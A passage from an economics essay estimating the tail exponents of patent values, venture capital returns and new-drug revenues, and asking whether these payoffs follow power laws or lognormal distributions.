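| 7 | 128 times | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Letting the value exponent vary from 0.6 to 1 widens the range of β to 3–8.3. Even at β = 3, a patent with ten times the citations of another would be worth a thousand times as much.

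### What the measured links between citations and value look like

Trajtenberg's study comes closest to measuring β. He had already used sales, prices and technical features to infer how much buyers of CT scanners valued each improvement. From this he estimated how much the new models in each year from 1973 to 1982 benefited a representative buyer, and how much they benefited all present and future buyers in total. Both estimates measure social value, not what the patent owners earned.

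The number of patents in a year was almost unrelated to these gains, with correlations between −0.28 and 0.13. Weighting each patent by one plus its citations raised the correlations to as much as 0.76. Trajtenberg then replaced each citation count C with C^a and found the power a that gave the highest correlation. The best power was between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the measure of gain and the set of patents. For example, with patents granted to firms in the industry and a three-month lag, the correlation with the representative buyer's gain peaked at 0.81 for a power of 1.3 and fell to 0.72 at 1.6.

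If β were this small for patents generally, citation exponents of 3 to 5 would imply value exponents of at least 2.1. For the CT patents alone, the citation exponent of 1.5 would imply a value exponent between 1.1 and 1.4, much closer to the range for money. The margin of error for those 17 patents includes exponents below one.

Ten yearly totals are a small sample for estimating a power, but they make a power of 4 look implausible. At β = 4, Hounsfield's patent would have about 95 percent of the combined weight of all 456 patents. But Trajtenberg counted it with the patents of 1973, a year that produced only about 4 percent of the decade's gains. One could argue that Hounsfield's patent deserves some credit for the gains of later years, because later scanners built on his invention, but a yearly comparison can't show how much.

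*Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* used the survey of German patent owners to compare citations directly with private value. It found that patents with higher estimated values received more citations, although "with considerable noise in the relationship". Among patents renewed to full term, a single US citation implied more than $1 million of value on average. If every citation added the same amount, β would be one for highly cited patents. However, an average does not show the shape of the relationship, and because patent values are so skewed, a few patents can strongly affect the average. *Citations, Family Size, Opposition and the Value of Patent Rights* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 2003), a later study of surveyed patent values, again found a positive link with citations.

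Some evidence suggests that the link is stronger at high citation counts. Sanditov describes a study by Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg in which patents with few citations had no significant effect on a company's market value, but patents with more citations did. This supports a β above one but does not show that it reaches 4.

The licence data provide less support. Sampat and Ziedonis found that citations predict whether a university licenses a patent. The predicted chance was 35 percent for a patent with 4 citations and about 53 percent for one with 28. But among licensed technologies, each additional citation went with only about 2.2 percent more revenue, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second method, less sensitive to extreme values, also found no significant effect. If β were 4, going from 8 citations, the sample average, to 9 would raise income by 60 percent.

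Citations may also follow commercial interest instead of predicting it. In the same data, only 14 percent of the citations to licensed patents came before the licence. Sampat and Ziedonis suggest that interest in a field attracts both licensees and other inventors, whose patents then cite the earlier ones. How much a licence earns depends on other things, such as competing technologies and the licensee's skill in developing and marketing the product.

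A single β may not exist. *Patent citations reexamined* describes work by Abrams, Akcigit and Popadak (2018), who found that market value rises with citations up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. Very high counts may therefore reflect strategic use of the patent system more than an important invention. If the most cited patents are not the most valuable, we can learn little about the far tail of value from the far tail of citations.

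### How noise can produce the heavier tail

The derivation above assumed that citations determine value exactly. In practice, patents with the same number of citations have very different values, and this variation can explain the gap without a large β. Write

V = c · N^β · E,

where E stands for everything that affects a patent's value but not its citations, such as the size of the market or the terms of the licence. Suppose that E is independent of N and has a power-law tail with exponent α_E. A patent with n citations is worth more than v when E exceeds v/(c·n^β). For large v, the probability of this is approximately

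constant · n^(β·α_E) · v^(−α_E).

As with random errors in owners' answers, averaging over all patents changes only the constant, so the exponent of value is α_E if β·α_E is less than α_N. For example, if β = 1.3, α_N = 4 and α_E = 0.7, citations alone would give value an exponent of about 3.1, but the variation in E reduces it to 0.7.

This explanation fits the evidence better than a β of 4 to 7 because it is consistent with the modest powers that Trajtenberg found, the noise in the German data and the weak link between citations and licence income. But no one has shown that E follows a power law, and a wide lognormal could produce similar exponents over the range of values in these samples. E may also not be independent of citations, since a product that sells well can attract inventors whose patents cite the original patent.

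Even with this much noise, citations help to find valuable patents. In the example, the chance of exceeding a very high value is proportional to n^0.91, so a patent with 50 citations is about eight times as likely to exceed it as a patent with 5. But the tail exponent is 0.7 in both groups, so a citation exponent of 3 to 5 does not show that value has a finite mean. Finding the exponent of value requires measuring the money. Researchers with both citation counts and values for the same patents could check this explanation by estimating the exponent of value separately for patents with few and many citations. If noise is the cause, both groups should have exponents close to that of the whole sample. If a steep power law links citations to value, values should vary little among patents with the same count.

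## Startup exits and venture returns

Venture capital funds buy shares in young, unlisted companies, most of which disappoint. They hope to sell the shares at an exit, when a larger firm buys the company or the company lists on a stock exchange. An exit produces a sum of money, so investors don't have to guess what a success was worth, whereas patent owners did. However, most exit prices are private, and a company that slowly declines may never have a final price.

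### Company value, return multiple and fund return

Writers on startups often mix up the value of a company at its exit, the return multiple on one investment in it, and the return of a fund that made many investments. Suppose an investor pays $1 million for a tenth of a company, which values the company at $10 million. The company later issues new shares to other investors, which reduces the first investor's holding to a twentieth. If a buyer then pays $1 billion for the company, its value has risen a hundredfold, but the first investor receives $50 million, a return multiple of 50.

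Contracts widen the difference between company values and investors' returns for weak companies, because venture investors often get their money back before the founders receive anything. In *Power Laws in Venture*, a 2015 post on the blog Reaction Wheel, the investor Jerry Neumann notes that a fund owning 20 percent of a company could recover its whole investment even if the company had lost most of its value. Among large successes, company values and return multiples should have similar tail exponents if entry prices and dilution vary much less than exit values.

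A fund's return is an average of many multiples, minus fees. Cochrane (2004), in *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital*, puts these fees at 2 to 3 percent a year plus 20 to 30 percent of the profits. If a fund spreads its money equally over n independent investments, each with the tail C·x^(−α), the average exceeds a very large x mainly when one of the multiples exceeds nx. The probability of this is approximately

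n · C · (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) · C · x^(−α).

A fund's returns have the same tail exponent, α, as the returns on a single investment. But with 30 investments and α = 1.3, the fund is only 36 percent as likely as a single investment to exceed a very high multiple. Most funds never come close to such multiples, so a slope fitted to ordinary fund returns is weak evidence about α.

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) compares the multiples of single startups with each investor's average, but its multiples measure growth in the amount invested between funding rounds, not cash returns. A startup that raises no new money within three years counts as zero.

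### Investments from 1969 to 1988

Scherer and colleagues used data compiled by Venture Economics and Horsley Keogh to analyse the gains and losses on 1,053 investments that US venture capital firms made between 1969 and 1988. The slopes are log-rank slopes, and the intervals use the corrected standard error.

| | Venture Economics | Horsley Keogh |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 383 | 670 |
| Top-tenth share | 62 percent | 59 percent |
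| Slope, all cases | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Slope, right tail | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cases in the right tail | 136 | 285 |
| 95 percent interval for the right tail | 0.74 to 1.20 | 0.75 to 1.05 |

Both right-tail slopes are below one, but both intervals include one. The tails also cover 36 and 43 percent of the investments, so they contain many moderate results. If the curve steepens further out, as it did for the German patents, the exponent for the largest successes would be higher.

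Value was less concentrated among companies than in the patent samples, where the top tenth of patents accounted for 81 percent or more of the total. Scherer and colleagues suggest that this is because a patent covers a narrower subject than a company does. A company can combine several patents and products, which averages out some of their differences.

### The exponent falls as investors wait

Scherer and colleagues also followed 131 venture-backed high-technology companies that listed between 1983 and 1986, and found usable prices for 110. For each of the 110, they calculated what $1,000 set aside in January 1983 would have become by the end of 1995, keeping the money in the NASDAQ index before the listing and after any takeover or delisting. The $1,000 for Adobe grew to $77,565 and the $1,000 for Amgen to $55,980. All 110 investments together were worth $534,580, slightly more than the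 $501,908 they would have been worth if held in the index throughout.

The slopes are based on the 52 companies still listed in 1995, plus Microsoft, which the original search had missed. The slope for the 13 most valuable holdings fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.95 in 1991 and 0.72 in 1995, although a summary table in the same paper gives 0.82 for 1995. For all 53 companies, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.47.

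With only 13 companies, the standard error is about 39 percent of the estimate, so none of these slopes is reliably above or below one. But we should expect the slope to fall if companies grow at different and unpredictable rates, because the differences compound. Using a model of venture investments, Cochrane estimates that the logarithm of a company's value has a standard deviation of 0.89 after one year. If yearly changes are independent, this becomes 0.89·√T after T years. The table shows how large the effect can be by giving the Hill estimates from a very large sample of these lognormal values.

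| Years held | Standard deviation of the logarithm | α from top quarter | α from top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.88 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 2.67 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The true mean is finite in every row, but an analyst who fitted a power law to the top quarter would conclude that it is finite after one year and infinite after four. An exponent for venture returns therefore means little unless we also know how long the investors held their shares.

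### AngelList's early-stage investments

The best-known recent estimate comes from AngelList, an online platform through which individuals invest in startups. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman 2020) uses 1,808 investments that people made through the platform before a company's Series C, usually its third large funding round. Each investment was at least a year old by June 2019 and had either ended in an exit or changed in value.

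Othman fitted a power law only to the investments that had made money, using the method of Clauset and colleagues, and reported an exponent of about 2.3. This is a density exponent, so the tail exponent is about 1.3 and the mean is finite. He also fitted a lognormal, which matched the data for returns of up to about 10 times cost. Under that lognormal, however, a return as large as the platform's best, which was over 100 times cost, would be almost impossible.

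Sampling error is probably not the main weakness. By the Hill formula, about 75 observations in the tail would be enough to distinguish an exponent of 1.3 from 1. The fit is imperfect, though. Othman mentions that 1 percent of the profitable investments had multiples of 22 or more, which implies an average slope of 1.5 between multiples of 1 and 22.

A more serious problem is that many of the gains existed only on paper. AngelList generally values a company at the price of its latest funding round, without an outside audit and without allowing for special rights attached to some of the shares. If a company raises no new money, AngelList keeps it at cost or may mark it down. If these valuations overstate the biggest successes most, the measured exponent is too low, as it would be if patent owners exaggerated the value of their most valuable patents. On the other hand, some of the investments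 were only a year old, and their returns would probably have spread out further with time.

Othman used the same data to recommend investing widely. He drew random portfolios of 10 investments and found that an equal stake in all 1,808 would have beaten 66 percent of them before fees. AngelList sells venture investments and typically takes 20 percent of the profit on each, so it gains if readers follow this advice. The result doesn't depend on a power law, because in any sufficiently skewed distribution, most small portfolios miss the few large winners and fall below the average.

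### An infinite mean at the seed stage

About six months earlier, Othman had made a stronger claim. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), he concluded that returns from seed investments, usually the first outside money a startup raises, have no finite mean (α ≤ 1). He advised investors to back every credible seed deal, because anyone who picks among them will eventually miss a winner worth more than everything they saved by avoiding bad deals.

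In the Kauffman Fellows interview *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman said that a startup can be expected to grow about as much in its third and fourth years together as in its first. Seed investors hold shares during the fastest growth, and that growth has the longest time to compound. Both make extreme multiples more common, so the exponent falls as a company ages. In Othman's model, it reaches one only after a little over five years.

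The claim covers only winning investments, but including the failures would change the constant C, not the exponent. Othman therefore says that his advice holds whether 10 or 90 percent of deals lose money. But the advice depends on recognising a "credible" deal in advance, and he concedes that his data on past AngelList winners give no guidance about future ones.

The five-year condition may explain why Othman found an infinite mean in 2019 but an exponent of 1.3 in 2020. The 2020 sample included younger investments and later funding rounds. The 2020 exponent was also fitted directly to returns, whereas the 2019 result came from a theoretical growth model whose parameters he had fitted to AngelList data. In the 2020 article, Othman called it an "unsettling implication" of an infinite mean that any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price. No investor could act on that, which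 suggests the model fails somewhere far out in the tail.

*How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) examined the portfolios of 10,665 investors on AngelList. Each additional company in a portfolio was associated with a median annual return 0.09 percentage points higher and a mean annual return 0.069 percentage points higher. Koh and Othman argued that the median would rise with portfolio size under any skewed distribution, but that a rising mean supports a tail exponent α < 1, because if the mean were finite, the expected return would not depend on portfolio size.

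This argument works for return multiples but not for the annual returns they measured. A multiple v earned over t years corresponds to an annual return of v^(1/t) − 1, which rises more and more slowly as v grows. Spreading money across more investments therefore raises the average annual return even when the average multiple stays the same. Suppose each investment pays either nothing or four times its cost after four years, with equal chances. The average multiple is 2 for any number of investments, but the average annual return is −29 percent with one investment and −5 percent with two independent ones.

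Koh and Othman also offer a rival explanation, that better investors make more investments. Some evidence suggests that investors differ in skill or access. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, tracked individual US venture capitalists and found that those with five earlier successes were about 7 percent more likely to succeed with their next investment. The top 1 percent of the investors accounted for about 57 percent of all net profits.

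### Other estimates

Neumann gathered or calculated 16 exponents in his 2015 post. Most are below one when we convert them from the density notation. He derived many from summary charts rather than the underlying data, and put their error at 0.1 to 0.2. The list mixes return multiples, company values and revenue growth, which Neumann expected to have the same exponent. It also includes two tail exponents for fund returns, 0.75 and 0.78, which are lower than those for most single investments. Averaging should make ordinary fund returns less extreme, so these two figures are probably unreliable.

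*The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017), a working paper from the European Investment Fund, a public investor in venture capital funds, has better data. It covers 2,065 early-stage investments that had already ended. The funds had to report every outcome, including complete losses, so the sample doesn't depend on voluntary disclosure. About 70 percent of the investments returned less than they cost. The 4 percent that returned more than five times their cost produced almost half of the total proceeds.

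Prencipe used the automatic cut-off rule and found a density exponent of 2.45 ± 0.09 for multiples above 2.35, which gives a tail exponent of 1.45. If the margin is one standard error, the 95 percent interval for the tail exponent is about 1.27 to 1.63, which excludes an infinite mean. The data were consistent with a power law in a statistical test, but Prencipe had fewer than 300 cases in the tail and could not rule out a lognormal. His sample excludes the roughly 1,500 investments that the funds still held, and some of the largest successes may take the longest to exit.

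| Payoff | Density exponent | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Neumann: multiples, funds under $100 million | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| Neumann: North American angel investors | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Neumann: investments tracked by Correlation Ventures | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Neumann: private companies worth over $1 billion | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| Neumann: multiples, funds of $500 million to $1 billion | 2.27 | 1.27 |
| Othman (2020): profitable early-stage investments | 2.3 | 1.3 |
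| Prencipe: completed European investments | 2.45 | 1.45 |

The two estimates from individual investment records, Othman's and Prencipe's, are both above one, but neither appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A peer-reviewed 2015 study by Crawford and co-authors did not test investment returns. According to *Sustainable Venture Capital* (2022), the study examined 12,000 firms and found power laws in 48 of 49 variables, such as revenue and number of employees.

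An exponent slightly above one also makes the mean depend on the largest possible multiple. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) proposes simulating returns with a density exponent of 2.05 (α = 1.05) and a minimum multiple of 0.35. The average multiple is then about 7.4 with no ceiling, 2.6 if multiples above 1,000 count as 1,000, and 1.9 if those above 50 count as 50. The preprint calls unlimited returns unrealistic and gives 50 to 1,000 as the range of maximum multiples over two decades. But Othman reports that Peter Thiel made about 2,200 times his money on Facebook, and Koh and Othman cite a multiple of roughly 5,000 for an early investment in Uber.

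### Failures that never receive a price

Many venture samples include a company only when it gets a new price, through an exit or another funding round. Successful companies are more likely to get one, so these samples overstate the average return. Cochrane gives an extreme example in which every company lists as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every measured return would then be tenfold, however many companies had failed.

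The share of companies that list at each age still contains information. If 10 percent list within a year, the top 10 percent of one-year outcomes must be at or above the listing threshold. Cochrane built this reasoning into a model in which the logarithm of a company's value changes every three months by a normally distributed amount. The chance of a new price rises with value V:

P(new price | V) = V^a / (V^a + e^(ab)),

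where a sets how steeply the chance rises and b is the logarithm of the value at which it reaches one half. Companies with low values may go out of business, and the rest stay private until the next quarter. Cochrane then chose the parameters that made the observed prices, exits and failures most probable.

The average return to a listing or acquisition was 698 percent before the correction, and the corrected average was 59 percent a year. Part of the fall is a change of units, because the 698 percent covers the whole period until the exit. The correction is still large, and Cochrane got similar results when he treated every company still private at the end of the data as worthless.

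The correction can change the tail exponent much less than it changes the mean. At very high values, the chance of a new price is close to one, so the data include nearly all the largest successes, and selection doesn't change the exponent far out in a power-law tail. At lower values, where the chance is roughly proportional to V^a, selection lowers the measured exponent by about a, as it could in the survey of full-term German patents.

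Cochrane judged that a lognormal described the observed returns well. Their logarithms had a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 1.35. In a very large sample from that lognormal, the Hill estimate would be 1.24 from the top quarter and 1.56 from the top tenth, close to the exponents that Othman and Prencipe reported. However, the standard deviation of returns was 3,282 percent in Cochrane's sample, compared with about 1,670 percent for the lognormal. A few of the largest successes seem to have been bigger than the lognormal would predict.

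### What one record exit does to a sample

The rocket and satellite company SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 in the largest share offering in history. The offer price valued it at about $1.77 trillion, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX goes public in the largest IPO ever*. It closed its first day worth $2.2 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO*. Analysts at Morningstar thought it was worth only $780 billion, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Eleven days after the listing, a Fortune headline reported that the stock had lost $400 billion in value. For comparison, Jackson and Strebulaev estimate that all the venture investments in their data made net profits of about $1.2 trillion after inflation, although only part of SpaceX's value is profit for venture investors.

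We can calculate what such a case does to a sample. If a Hill estimate α_old comes from k payoffs above a cut-off u, adding one payoff x gives a new estimate α_new, where

1/α_new = (k/α_old + ln(x/u)) / (k + 1).

The table starts with a hypothetical sample of 50 companies worth more than $1 billion each, with an average value of $5 billion and an exponent of 1.13, as in Neumann's list. It then adds SpaceX at each of the three valuations. The last two rows use return multiples instead. They assume 2,065 equal investments with an average multiple of 1.16, which is Prencipe's cost-weighted average, and about 260 cases in the tail, a number inferred from his margin of error.

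| Case added | Mean before | Mean after | α before | α after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX at $780 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SpaceX at $1.77 trillion | $5 billion | $40 billion | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| SpaceX at $2.2 trillion | $5 billion | $48 billion | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| An investment that returns 2,200 times its cost | 1.16 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| An investment that returns 5,000 times its cost | 1.16 | 3.6 | 1.45 | 1.40 |

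Adding SpaceX to the small sample multiplies the mean by at least four, and using the highest valuation instead of the lowest more than doubles it again. The exponent hardly depends on the valuation because the Hill estimator uses logarithms. Adding SpaceX lowers the exponent to about one, but the standard error with 50 companies is 0.16, so the change is within ordinary sampling error. In the larger sample, adding an investment like the one in Uber triples the mean and lowers the exponent by only 0.05. The exponent can therefore be fairly stable even when the mean depends on whether the sample happens to include one extraordinary company.

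These calculations add a case because it is known to be huge, which no fair sampling method would do. But leaving such companies out also biases a sample, and a fixed closing date can easily exclude them. SpaceX was founded in 2002, so a study that followed companies for even 20 years would have ended before its listing.

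## Revenues from new drugs

Data companies record what pharmacies and hospitals spend on each drug every year. Analysts can therefore value a drug from recorded spending rather than from an owner's guess, as with patents, or the price of a funding round, as with startups. They still have to estimate how much of the revenue is profit and what the drug will earn in later years. The economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon made these estimates for two generations of US drugs, and Scherer and colleagues fitted slopes to the results. These are the only two samples in their table with right-tail slopes above one.

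### From yearly sales to a present value

*A New Look at the Returns and Risks to Pharmaceutical R&D* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1990) covers 100 drugs introduced in the United States between 1970 and 1979. It excludes cancer drugs, which companies typically developed with the National Institutes of Health, and drugs discovered by universities and other non-profit institutions.

They had 8 to 17 years of actual US sales for each drug, up to 1986, and assumed each drug would stay on the market for 25 years. They projected sales for the remaining years along a typical curve, on which a drug loses 60 percent of its sales to generic copies within five years of its patent expiring. They multiplied US sales by 1.9 to include foreign sales, then by the industry's average profit margin before research costs and tax. After subtracting tax at 35 percent, they discounted each year's profit back to the launch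 date at 9 percent a year, their estimate of the industry's cost of capital.

For example, suppose a drug has US sales of $100 million in its tenth year, which implies worldwide sales of $190 million. The margin that year is 40 percent, which leaves $76 million before tax and $49 million after tax. That $49 million is worth about $21 million at launch. Grabowski and Vernon also deducted launch promotion, factories and working capital, all as fixed proportions of sales.

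The average drug had a present value of $83.5 million in 1986 dollars, barely more than the average development cost of $81 million, which includes failed candidates. Only the top 30 drugs covered that cost. The top ten averaged $457 million each and made up 55 percent of the total value. The average without the ulcer drug Tagamet is 14 percent lower than the average for all 100 drugs, which implies that Tagamet was worth about $1.2 billion.

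In *Returns to R&D on new drug introductions in the 1980s* (1994), Grabowski and Vernon repeated the analysis for drugs introduced from 1980 to 1984. Those drugs did somewhat better, with an average value of $22 million after research costs, in 1990 dollars.

### The fitted slopes

Scherer and colleagues fitted log-rank slopes to both sets of present values.

| | Drugs of the 1970s | Drugs of 1980–1984 |
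|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 98 | 66 |
| Top-tenth share | 55 percent | 48 percent |
| Slope, all cases | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Slope, right tail | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| Cases in the right tail | 23 | 17 |

The slopes over all cases are almost the same as the 0.42 for German patents. Drugs differ from German patents only in the upper part of the distribution, where the slope for patents is 0.87. The tails contain so few cases that the 95 percent intervals for their slopes run from about 0.5 to 1.9 and from 0.4 to 2.3. Both intervals include values below 1, so an infinite mean remains possible for both cohorts.

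The slope over all cases is low because many drugs earn very little. Companies often learn how well a drug will sell only near the end of clinical trials, after spending most of the research money. It then makes sense to market any drug that will cover its remaining costs, even if it will never earn back what was spent on research.

### Later drugs

Grabowski and Vernon (2000), in *The Distribution of Sales Revenues from Pharmaceutical Innovation*, examined 110 drugs introduced between 1988 and 1992, this time using US sales instead of profits. In the seventh year after launch, the top tenth of drugs accounted for 56 percent of sales, compared with 48 percent for the drugs of 1980 to 1984. Part of the increase came from 28 "orphan" drugs, most of which sold little. These drugs have special legal status in the United States because they treat conditions with fewer than 200,000 patients. Without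 them, the top tenth's share was 52 percent.

Grabowski and Vernon did not estimate an exponent for the later cohort. In the earlier cohorts, shares of 55 and 48 percent corresponded to slopes of 1.22 and 1.36, so a share of 56 percent suggests a slope of about 1.2. This estimate is rough because one year's sales may be distributed differently from lifetime profits.

A company's results can be unpredictable even when drug revenues have a finite mean. Nine of the companies that Grabowski and Vernon examined each spent $300 million to $500 million a year on research in the mid-1980s. The combined seventh-year sales of each company's new drugs ranged from under $100 million to more than $3 billion.

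In *Quantifying Market Trajectories*, Tendler, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) collected the highest annual US sales, adjusted for inflation, of each of 391 drugs launched since 2000. The mean was $1,132 million and the median $462 million. They also published several percentiles, and the average slope between each percentile and the next shows how the slope changes along the distribution.

| Range of peak US sales | Share of drugs above the lower and upper end | Average slope |
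|---|---|---|
| $159 million to $462 million | 75 and 50 percent | 0.38 |
| $462 million to $1.24 billion | 50 and 25 percent | 0.70 |
| $1.24 billion to $4.83 billion | 25 and 5 percent | 1.19 |
| $4.83 billion to $15.1 billion (the maximum) | 5 and 0.3 percent | 2.6 |

The third row is close to the right-tail slopes that Scherer and colleagues found for much older drugs. The fourth is very uncertain because it depends on a single drug at its upper end. Tendler and colleagues describe the distribution as lognormal, but its far tail looks thinner than a lognormal's. With a lognormal that has the same 25th and 75th percentiles, the best seller among 391 drugs would typically reach about $38 billion, rather than the observed $15.1 billion.

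The sample has two biases. Tendler and colleagues required at least five consecutive years of sales data, which excludes drugs that companies withdrew early. Some of the most successful drugs may also not have reached their peak sales yet. More than a quarter of the drugs had slow, prolonged sales growth and took a median of nine years to peak, and this group had the highest average peak sales.

*Assessing the Financial Value of Decentralized Clinical Trials* gives similar results for 243 drugs that US regulators approved between 2007 and 2017. Their peak annual sales had a mean of $1,852 million and a median of $717 million. In both samples the mean is about two and a half times the median, compared with nearly eight times for individual European patents.

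The GLP-1 medicines for diabetes and obesity have a much larger potential market than most drugs, and could lengthen the tail. Adding one drug with peak US sales of $30 billion, twice the sample's maximum, to the sample would raise the mean by only 6.5 percent, to $1,206 million, and lower the last slope in the table from 2.6 to about 1.7. The added drug would need US sales of about $100 billion a year to bring that slope down to one.

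### An estimate of two thirds

The physicist Didier Sornette reached a different conclusion from the same drugs. His paper *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* cites his unpublished estimate that Grabowski and Vernon's present values follow a power law with α ≈ 2/3. At that exponent, the typical return per drug grows with the square root of the number of drugs, so merging two equal companies would raise it by about 41 percent.

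Sornette used averages for each tenth of the drugs, and only two or three of those ten points fall in the top quarter. A line through all ten mainly describes the middle of the distribution, where slopes near two thirds are common. In the recent US data, the slope is 0.70 between the median and the 75th percentile. Grabowski and Vernon report 1997 sales for a worldwide sample of 315 drugs from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the slope in that sample is 0.63 between sales of $50 million and $500 million.

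Sornette also had to explain why Scherer (1998), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had found that drug profits had a thinner tail than a power law. He argued that sales do follow a power law and that subtracting costs bends the line. If sales S have tail exponent α and each drug has a fixed cost c, then

P(S − c > x) ≈ C · (x + c)^(−α).

On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve at x is α·x/(x + c), which is always less than α and approaches it as x grows. Subtracting a fixed cost can therefore bend the line, but it makes the measured slope too low, so it could not turn a true exponent of 2/3 into right-tail slopes of 1.22 and 1.36. Grabowski and Vernon also deducted costs in proportion to sales, which doesn't bend the line.

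### Why the tail may be thinner

Scherer and colleagues suggest that drug values are less concentrated because several patents often protect one drug. But adding up independent patent values with the same power-law tail would leave the exponent unchanged, as combining investments in a fund does. Bundling could raise the measured exponent if the sample is small, by evening out the moderate values, or if patent values are really lognormal. But if patent values follow a true power law with an exponent below one, bundling does not explain an exponent above one for drugs. The patents on a drug are also rarely independent, since most would be worth little if the drug did not sell.

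The estimated tail for drugs also depends on the unit of counting. Novo Nordisk sells the GLP-1 compound semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for obesity. Counting brands instead of compounds would split semaglutide's revenue and make the tail look thinner.

Scherer and colleagues' other explanation is that Grabowski and Vernon assumed the same profit margin for every drug in a given year. The top tenth of the 1980–1984 drugs had 48 percent of both sales and profits, as we would expect under that assumption. If best sellers have higher margins, their profits are too low in the data and the estimated exponent is too high. If profit grows as S^γ, where S is sales, the exponent is divided by γ, so γ = 1.22 would reduce the 1970s estimate to one. A drug with ten times the sales of another would then need a margin about 1.7 times as high, for example 50 percent instead of 30. Such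 a difference is possible, but margins could not keep rising with sales indefinitely, because a margin cannot exceed 100 percent.

The number of patients and competition also limit revenue from the best-selling drugs. A high price can make up for a small number of patients. The anaemia drug epoetin alfa had orphan status and still ranked in the top tenth of its cohort. Competitors copy the idea behind a successful drug. Within about a decade of Tagamet's launch in 1978, three other ulcer drugs had entered the market, and one of them, Zantac, was outselling it.

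After a drug's patent expires, generic copies take most of its sales. Grabowski and Vernon projected that a drug with sales of at least $50 million a year would lose 43 percent in the first year after expiry and 42 percent of the remainder in the second, leaving about a third. They projected no generic competition for drugs with lower sales. These losses narrow the gap between large and small products, but they reduce sales of all the large ones by about the same proportion, so they barely change the slope among them.

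Differences in the length of protection also seem too small to explain much of the variation in drug values. *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* examined 153 drugs with high sales in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Years 10 to 13 contributed 27 percent of the 13-year value for small-molecule drugs and 33 percent for biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. Losing those four years would reduce a drug's value by about a third at most, whereas the values of drugs in the top quarter can differ more than tenfold.

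### Counting the candidates that failed

All of these samples contain only drugs that reached the market. We can estimate the effect of including failed candidates from success rates that Edwin Mansfield and his students collected from 16 chemical, drug, electronics and petroleum companies. On average, 57 percent of research projects met their technical goals, and the companies brought 65 percent of those to market, or 37 percent of all projects.

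At that rate, the 100 drugs of the 1970s would have come from about 270 candidates, of which 170 earned nothing. Including the failures lowers the average present value from $83.5 million to about $31 million. As with failed startups, the tail exponent stays at 1.22, because it is the slope through the 23 drugs in the tail, whose values and ranks don't change. The true success rate for drugs may be well below 37 percent, which would lower the average further without changing the exponent.

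However, the measured exponent can change if the analyst always uses the top quarter of the sample. A quarter of 270 candidates is 67, so the fit would include 44 more drugs from the shallower part of the curve and give a lower slope. The top quarter of marketed drugs is only the top 9 percent of candidates. Samples of patents include many inventions that never reached the market, so their top quarter extends further down the distribution, which lowers the slope if values are lognormal. But this can't explain the difference between drugs and the German patents, whose slope comes from about the top tenth of the full-term patents.

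## Whether the tails are power laws or lognormal

A line fitted to the largest payoffs on a log-log plot gives a tail exponent, but it does not show whether the curve stays straight beyond them, like a power law, or keeps bending downwards, like a lognormal. An exponent below one implies an infinite mean only if the curve stays straight. The economists who collected most of the data favour the lognormal, but others who studied similar data favour a power law, at least for the largest payoffs.

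### The case for each side

Harhoff and colleagues fitted three distributions to the German patent values: a lognormal, a Pareto and a Singh-Maddala. They compared the fits on graphs and by maximum likelihood. The Singh-Maddala distribution has

P(X > x) = (1 + (x/b)^a)^(−q),

where b sets the scale, and a and q set the shape. On logarithmic axes the curve is nearly flat well below b, and far above b it approaches a power law with tail exponent a·q. It can therefore follow the bend in the German data and still end in a power law, which a plain Pareto cannot do. The lognormal nevertheless appeared to fit best, although it has two adjustable parameters and the Singh-Maddala has three.

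Scherer found that university royalties, drug profits and returns on venture investments were also closer to lognormal than to Pareto.

Silverberg and Verspagen disputed this for the tails, and Sanditov attributes the disagreement to the choice of cut-off. Harhoff and colleagues included every patent worth more than DM 23,000 in the tail, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen found that a Pareto distribution fits better when the cut-off is chosen correctly.

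The objection has some force. DM 23,000 is not much more than the DM 16,075 that owners had paid in renewal fees, so this "tail" probably included most of the sample. A Pareto that starts there must fit both the many patents of moderate value and the few very valuable ones, and almost any curve that bends will fit better. The objection is weaker against the Singh-Maddala result, because that distribution can bend too. But likelihood depends on every patent in the comparison, and the right tail contains only about a tenth of the sample, so the lognormal could have had the higher likelihood because it fit the other nine tenths better.

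For startups, Othman rejected the lognormal because AngelList's best return would have been almost impossible under the one he fitted. But the comparison was uneven, because he fitted the lognormal to the overall spread of returns, most of them small, and did not report testing it against a power law on the large returns alone.

His sample also mixed investments of different ages, and a single lognormal can fail to fit such a sample even when returns at each age are exactly lognormal. Suppose half the investments are one year old and half are four, and the logarithm of the multiple has a standard deviation of 0.89 after one year and 1.78 after four, as in the earlier example. If the median multiple is one at both ages, about 1 investment in 410 returns more than a hundred times its cost. A single lognormal with the same overall spread predicts only 1 in 1,880.

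### How a lognormal imitates an exponent near one

The slope of a lognormal curve on logarithmic axes changes from point to point. At a payoff whose logarithm lies z standard deviations above average, the local slope is

φ(z) / (σ · Q(z)),

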